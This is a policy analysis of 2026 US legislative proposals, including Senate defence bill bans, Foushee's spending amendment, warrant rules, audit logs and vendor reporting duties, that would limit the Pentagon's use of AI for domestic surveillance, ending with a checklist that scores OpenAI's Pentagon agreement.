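The proposal closest to becoming law is in the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill, the annual bill that sets military policy. It would stop the department from using AI for "certain domestic surveillance activities", according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The ban is probably in section 1651, headed "Improvements regarding guidance and prohibition on use of certain artificial intelligence" in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

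Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, a separate bill, contains the same prohibition. It would let the defence secretary waive its limits on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances. The Senate's defence bill drops that waiver, which never covered surveillance. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would also bar the department from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

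A lot depends on how the final law defines "certain". According to Just Security, the Senate bills are broadly similar in prohibiting "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting of individuals in the United States". If the law used those words, the Pentagon could not escape the ban by arguing that surveillance means only collecting data. The ban would also protect foreigners in the United States, such as a Brazilian student in Ohio.

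A summary from Senator Slotkin's office, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), describes existing law as protecting people from profiling "based solely on" their speech, association or assembly. A ban that included the word "solely" would be much easier to avoid, because an Army command could say it profiled marchers partly to protect a nearby base.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. By 15 October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers usually negotiate a compromise and vote on it in December or January. No compromise text seems to have appeared by early December, so negotiators could still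 change or drop the ban.

Just Security found the House's AI safeguards less prescriptive. They include a programme for reporting AI incidents and an update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, but Just Security mentions no House ban on domestic surveillance.

Even the Senate's ban would not cover the FBI, the CIA or immigration agencies, which are outside the Defense Department. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a separate title on AI and would be a natural place for an equivalent rule.

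### Cutting off the money

Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on something. In June 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee proposed such a ban for the House defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would stop the department from buying or operating an AI system used for "any domestic surveillance activities that would require a warrant" if a police officer carried them out. It would also cover AI used for activities that violate the Privacy Act of 1974 or the department's own privacy directive. There is no sign that the House adopted the amendment.

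Foushee's definition of domestic surveillance is better than those in the published AI contracts. It covers "monitoring, identification, tracking, profiling, or predictive analytics of individuals or groups", inside the United States or directed at U.S. persons, so it includes analysis of data the government already has.

But her warrant test leaves the dispute over purchased data unsettled. If an Army command buys the phone locations of a city's residents and profiles them, the ban applies only if a police officer would have needed a warrant to buy the same data.

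The marchers would have better protection than the city's other residents because the Privacy Act generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights. That includes a file on who attended a march. The Act makes exceptions for authorized law enforcement and for records that a statute allows. Under Foushee's amendment, an agency that used AI to create such a file unlawfully would risk losing its funding for the system.

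That penalty may be too severe to work. Read literally, the amendment would cut off money for the whole system, so after one unlawful project the department could lose a model that thousands of people use for translation and logistics. Government lawyers would therefore have a strong reason to find that no violation had occurred.

### What happened to Total Information Awareness

Congress has used a spending ban against surveillance technology before. In 2002, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Total Information Awareness, a programme that aimed to find terrorists by looking for patterns in travel, payment, medical and other records. In September 2003, after months of public criticism, Congress prohibited spending on the programme and shut the office that ran it.

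The same law exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for counterterrorism intelligence, which Congress described in a classified annex. Agencies could deploy these tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens.

In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two central parts of the programme had moved to a research office at NSA headquarters and been renamed Basketball and Topsail. At a public hearing that February, Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the opposition in the Senate, asked intelligence officials whether projects had continued elsewhere. The director of national intelligence said he did not know, and his deputy, a former NSA director, offered to answer in private.

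The ban ended a public programme designed to search Americans' personal records, and the tools that survived may have stayed within the exception. But the public couldn't check whether agencies used them only on foreigners, and even the ban's leading supporter couldn't get a public answer.

Foushee's amendment has a similar exception, since it would not limit the defence secretary's authority to conduct "lawful foreign intelligence activities". The scan of five million Americans' records for foreign agents would probably fall within that exception.

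A language model is also harder to defund than Total Information Awareness was. That programme had its own office and budget, so Congress knew what to cut. An Army command might profile marchers with the same subscription it uses to translate manuals, leaving Congress no separate payment to cut. A ban on funding purchases of Americans' location data would be easier to enforce, because each purchase produces an invoice that an auditor can find.

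Congress usually has to renew spending bans every year. The 2027 defence spending bill was still a committee draft in mid-November (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026).

### Warrants for searches and purchased data

A warrant rule would require an agency to get a judge's approval before it could access data and process them with a model. In April 2024, an amendment to require warrants for U.S. person queries of Section 702 data failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

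H.R. 7901, a surveillance reform bill, would protect against warrantless queries for the messages of U.S. persons and anyone in the United States. It would also limit how long agencies keep Section 702 data and prohibit "reverse targeting", in which an agency targets a foreigner to collect the messages of someone in the United States. The House had not passed the bill by early December.

A rule about queries could miss much of what AI does, such as a summary of the Lisbon target's messages that also profiles his cousin in Denver. The law would need to define a query as any instruction that makes software retrieve, rank or organize messages by person. Without that definition, agencies could treat the summary as sorting rather than a query, as the FBI did with its participants filter. A workable rule might let the model summarize the file with Americans' names masked and require a warrant to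 unmask them.

The main model for a law on purchased data is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The act might not have covered an ordinary Army command, which is neither a police force nor an intelligence agency, so a new version should cover the whole Defense Department.

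Congress has also considered milder rules. H.R. 5167, the House intelligence bill for fiscal 2026, had sections on auditing agencies' spending on commercially available information and on quarterly briefings about those purchases, according to Bill Sponsor. Another section would have required agencies to purge data about U.S. persons that they had collected incidentally, but this would do little about a file the Army bought because it listed Americans. It is unclear whether these sections became law.

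### Logs that outsiders can read

The fiscal 2026 defence authorization act requires intelligence agencies to track how their AI systems perform, including on "lawfulness". Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, welcomes the requirement but calls the framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance. That guidance called for evaluation by an independent reviewing authority and for whistleblower channels, though agencies had broad discretion to waive its safeguards.

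Some of the 2026 bills go further. Gillibrand's bill would require documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of military AI. The Senate defence bill would create a repository of incidents in which autonomous weapons or military AI failed. These records would help investigators after an airstrike goes wrong, but they may not help much with surveillance. If a model writes 900 accurate profiles on request, it has not failed, so people might not report an incident.

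A bill by Senator Adam Schiff, *S-4402-119*, deals with surveillance more directly. It would require a report on how agencies use AI to access FISA data that still includes Americans' identifying details. The bill is in committee. A single report would show Congress how agencies were using AI when it was written, but it would not let anyone inspect later use.

To back a contract properly, a law would have to require a complete log of requests and answers on every network, including isolated ones. It would also have to give an inspector general or the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board the right to read the log without asking the agency for permission each time. The board would need enough members to open new projects and a mandate beyond counterterrorism.

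### A vendor's right to report

The Senate defence bill already sets out much of a process for companies to report problems. Section 1634 covers companies that have or seek AI contracts with the department worth at least $100 million in total, if they or their model's developer spent at least $1 billion on AI research in the previous three years. It therefore also applies to a platform contractor that uses another company's model. These companies would have 72 hours to tell the defence secretary about an "acute national security risk", and the secretary would then have seven days to tell the Armed Services Committees.

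Congress could therefore learn of a problem within ten days, whereas the FISA Court did not learn of some NSA violations for years. But the section is mainly about spies, theft and sabotage at the AI companies. It also mentions "misuse" of models, and a company could argue that illegal surveillance qualifies if it threatens national security, but the company would be sending that argument to the head of the department it was accusing.

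Congress could make the section far more useful with a small amendment that adds suspected breaches of a legal or contractual limit on surveillance to the list and lets companies report them directly to the inspector general and the committees. A vendor's auditor could then report the 900 profiles through that channel. The section already calls for procedures to protect classified information in the reports.

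Companies would still hesitate to report their largest customers. A duty to report might work better than a right, because a company could tell the Pentagon that it had no choice.

### Publishing the terms

The fiscal 2026 act directed intelligence agencies to develop model contract terms, but Toh points out that agencies don't have to use them. The terms mostly concern the government's rights in data and its dependence on vendors, not limits on surveillance.

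Congress could instead require the department to publish every clause that limits how it may use a model, along with any amendment. OpenAI has already published some of its surveillance terms, apparently without harming any operation, so secrecy is hard to justify for this part of a contract. The department could keep prices, technical details and mission names secret. Publication would show whether the March 2026 wording was ever signed and would let competitors copy a good clause, but it would not reveal a breach.

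The table matches each weakness with the nearest current proposal.

| Weakness of a private limit | Public measure | Nearest proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency can switch vendors | Ban on defined uses | Senate defence bill; Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills | In the Senate committee's bill; no final text |
| A breach costs the agency little | Spending ban | Foushee's amendment | Proposed in June; no sign of adoption |
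| "Lawful" depends on the agency's view | Warrants for queries and purchased data | H.R. 7901 for queries; the 2024 bill on purchases | H.R. 7901 not passed; the 2024 bill expired |
| The vendor can't see the use | Logs open to independent reviewers | Gillibrand's bill, in part | Not passed |
| Cleared staff can't tell anyone | Right to report to Congress or an inspector general | Section 1634 of the Senate defence bill, if amended | No final text |
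| The public can't read the terms | Mandatory publication | No close match | – |

### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Its commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes them as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

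In early December, the administration's AI task force met the companies and set a 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

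That description suggests the auditors would examine the companies' own models and controls. Nothing published about the accord gives them authority over what a government customer does with a model, and a company could not on its own let them read logs on a classified network. An auditor could certify that OpenAI had excellent controls while an Army command was using OpenAI's model to profile marchers.

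The accord also leaves out some of the companies that matter most for classified work. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks, but only OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX have signed the accord. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection have not, although the first three run clouds that could hold the servers and logs an auditor would want to inspect.

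Still, the auditors could answer some questions without entering a classified network. They could test how often OpenAI's surveillance classifier misses prohibited requests in a realistic set of examples, and count the cleared staff available to review its alerts. They could also check whether an engineer at a military site has a lawful way to report a concern to headquarters. The companies would have to include these questions in the auditors' instructions and let the auditors publish the answers. It is unclear whether any company plans to.

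### The case for relying on existing law

Senator Slotkin's office says her ban on domestic mass surveillance reinforces protections that already exist under the Constitution, FISA and other laws. A sceptic could fairly ask what the ban adds, since an illegal search is illegal whether or not the analyst uses AI, and a law written for current models may not suit later ones.

Broad definitions can also cover work that few people object to. A ban on "profiling" people in the United States might stop the Army from vetting guards at a base or using phone data to find families stranded by a hurricane. A senior defence official told Reuters that overly strict limits in AI contracts could "threaten military missions", as quoted in Townhall's *The Curse of Being a Historian* (2026). He wanted flexible access to keep up with China and Russia. Government inspectors and lawyers can see the classified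 details of each case, so they may be better placed than Congress to judge whether data is being used for a rescue or a watch list.

These are good reasons to define a ban narrowly, with exceptions for rescues and for the department's own staff. But they are not evidence that existing law is enough, given the government's view that it may buy location data without a warrant. A new rule on buying data would apply whether the government analyzed the data with a spreadsheet or a language model, so it would not become outdated when the technology changed.

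The record of internal oversight also supports the case for legislation more than defenders of internal oversight suggest. The FBI's compliance improved after Congress required advance approvals and full audits in 2024, though the FBI had started tightening its own rules earlier. The overseers who would have to monitor AI use have lost members, staff or independence since January 2025.

The argument that the military needs flexibility is weakest against logging and reporting requirements, because a commander can carry out a mission while software records the requests, and an inspector general can read the record afterwards. If Congress can't agree on a definition of domestic surveillance, it could pass these requirements first and then use the logs to write a better ban.

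### A checklist, applied to OpenAI's agreement

The five conditions for enforcement can serve as a checklist for any proposed limit. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is the most useful test case because the company has published more of its contract terms than its competitors have.

| Condition | What to check | Score for OpenAI's agreement | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit clearly forbids the use | Does it cover analysis and purchased data, whatever the agency's purpose? | Partly met: the March wording covers purchased data but applies only to "intentional" surveillance | Whether the Pentagon signed that wording, and how the contract defines its terms |
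| Someone with an interest in enforcing it can see the use | Is there a complete log, and can someone independent read it? | Partly met: OpenAI runs the model in the cloud and has cleared staff | Who holds the logs, and whether OpenAI can see compartmented work |
| Someone can stop it | Can anyone block the request or suspend that use alone? | Unknown: OpenAI claims control of its safety stack, but the Pentagon may use the model for "all lawful purposes" | Whether OpenAI may block a lawful request |
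| A costly remedy follows | Are there fixed damages, deletion of the files or a quick ruling? | Probably not met: OpenAI mentions only termination | Notice, cure and dispute terms |
| It survives pressure | Would the limit remain if the agency objected or changed vendors? | Probably not met: the Pentagon has other suppliers, and no statute contains the same limit | Whether OpenAI would refuse to drop it, and what Congress will pass |

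The agreement does not clearly meet any of the five conditions. Publishing its redacted "System Oversight" section might show who can read the logs and whether OpenAI can stop a prohibited use.
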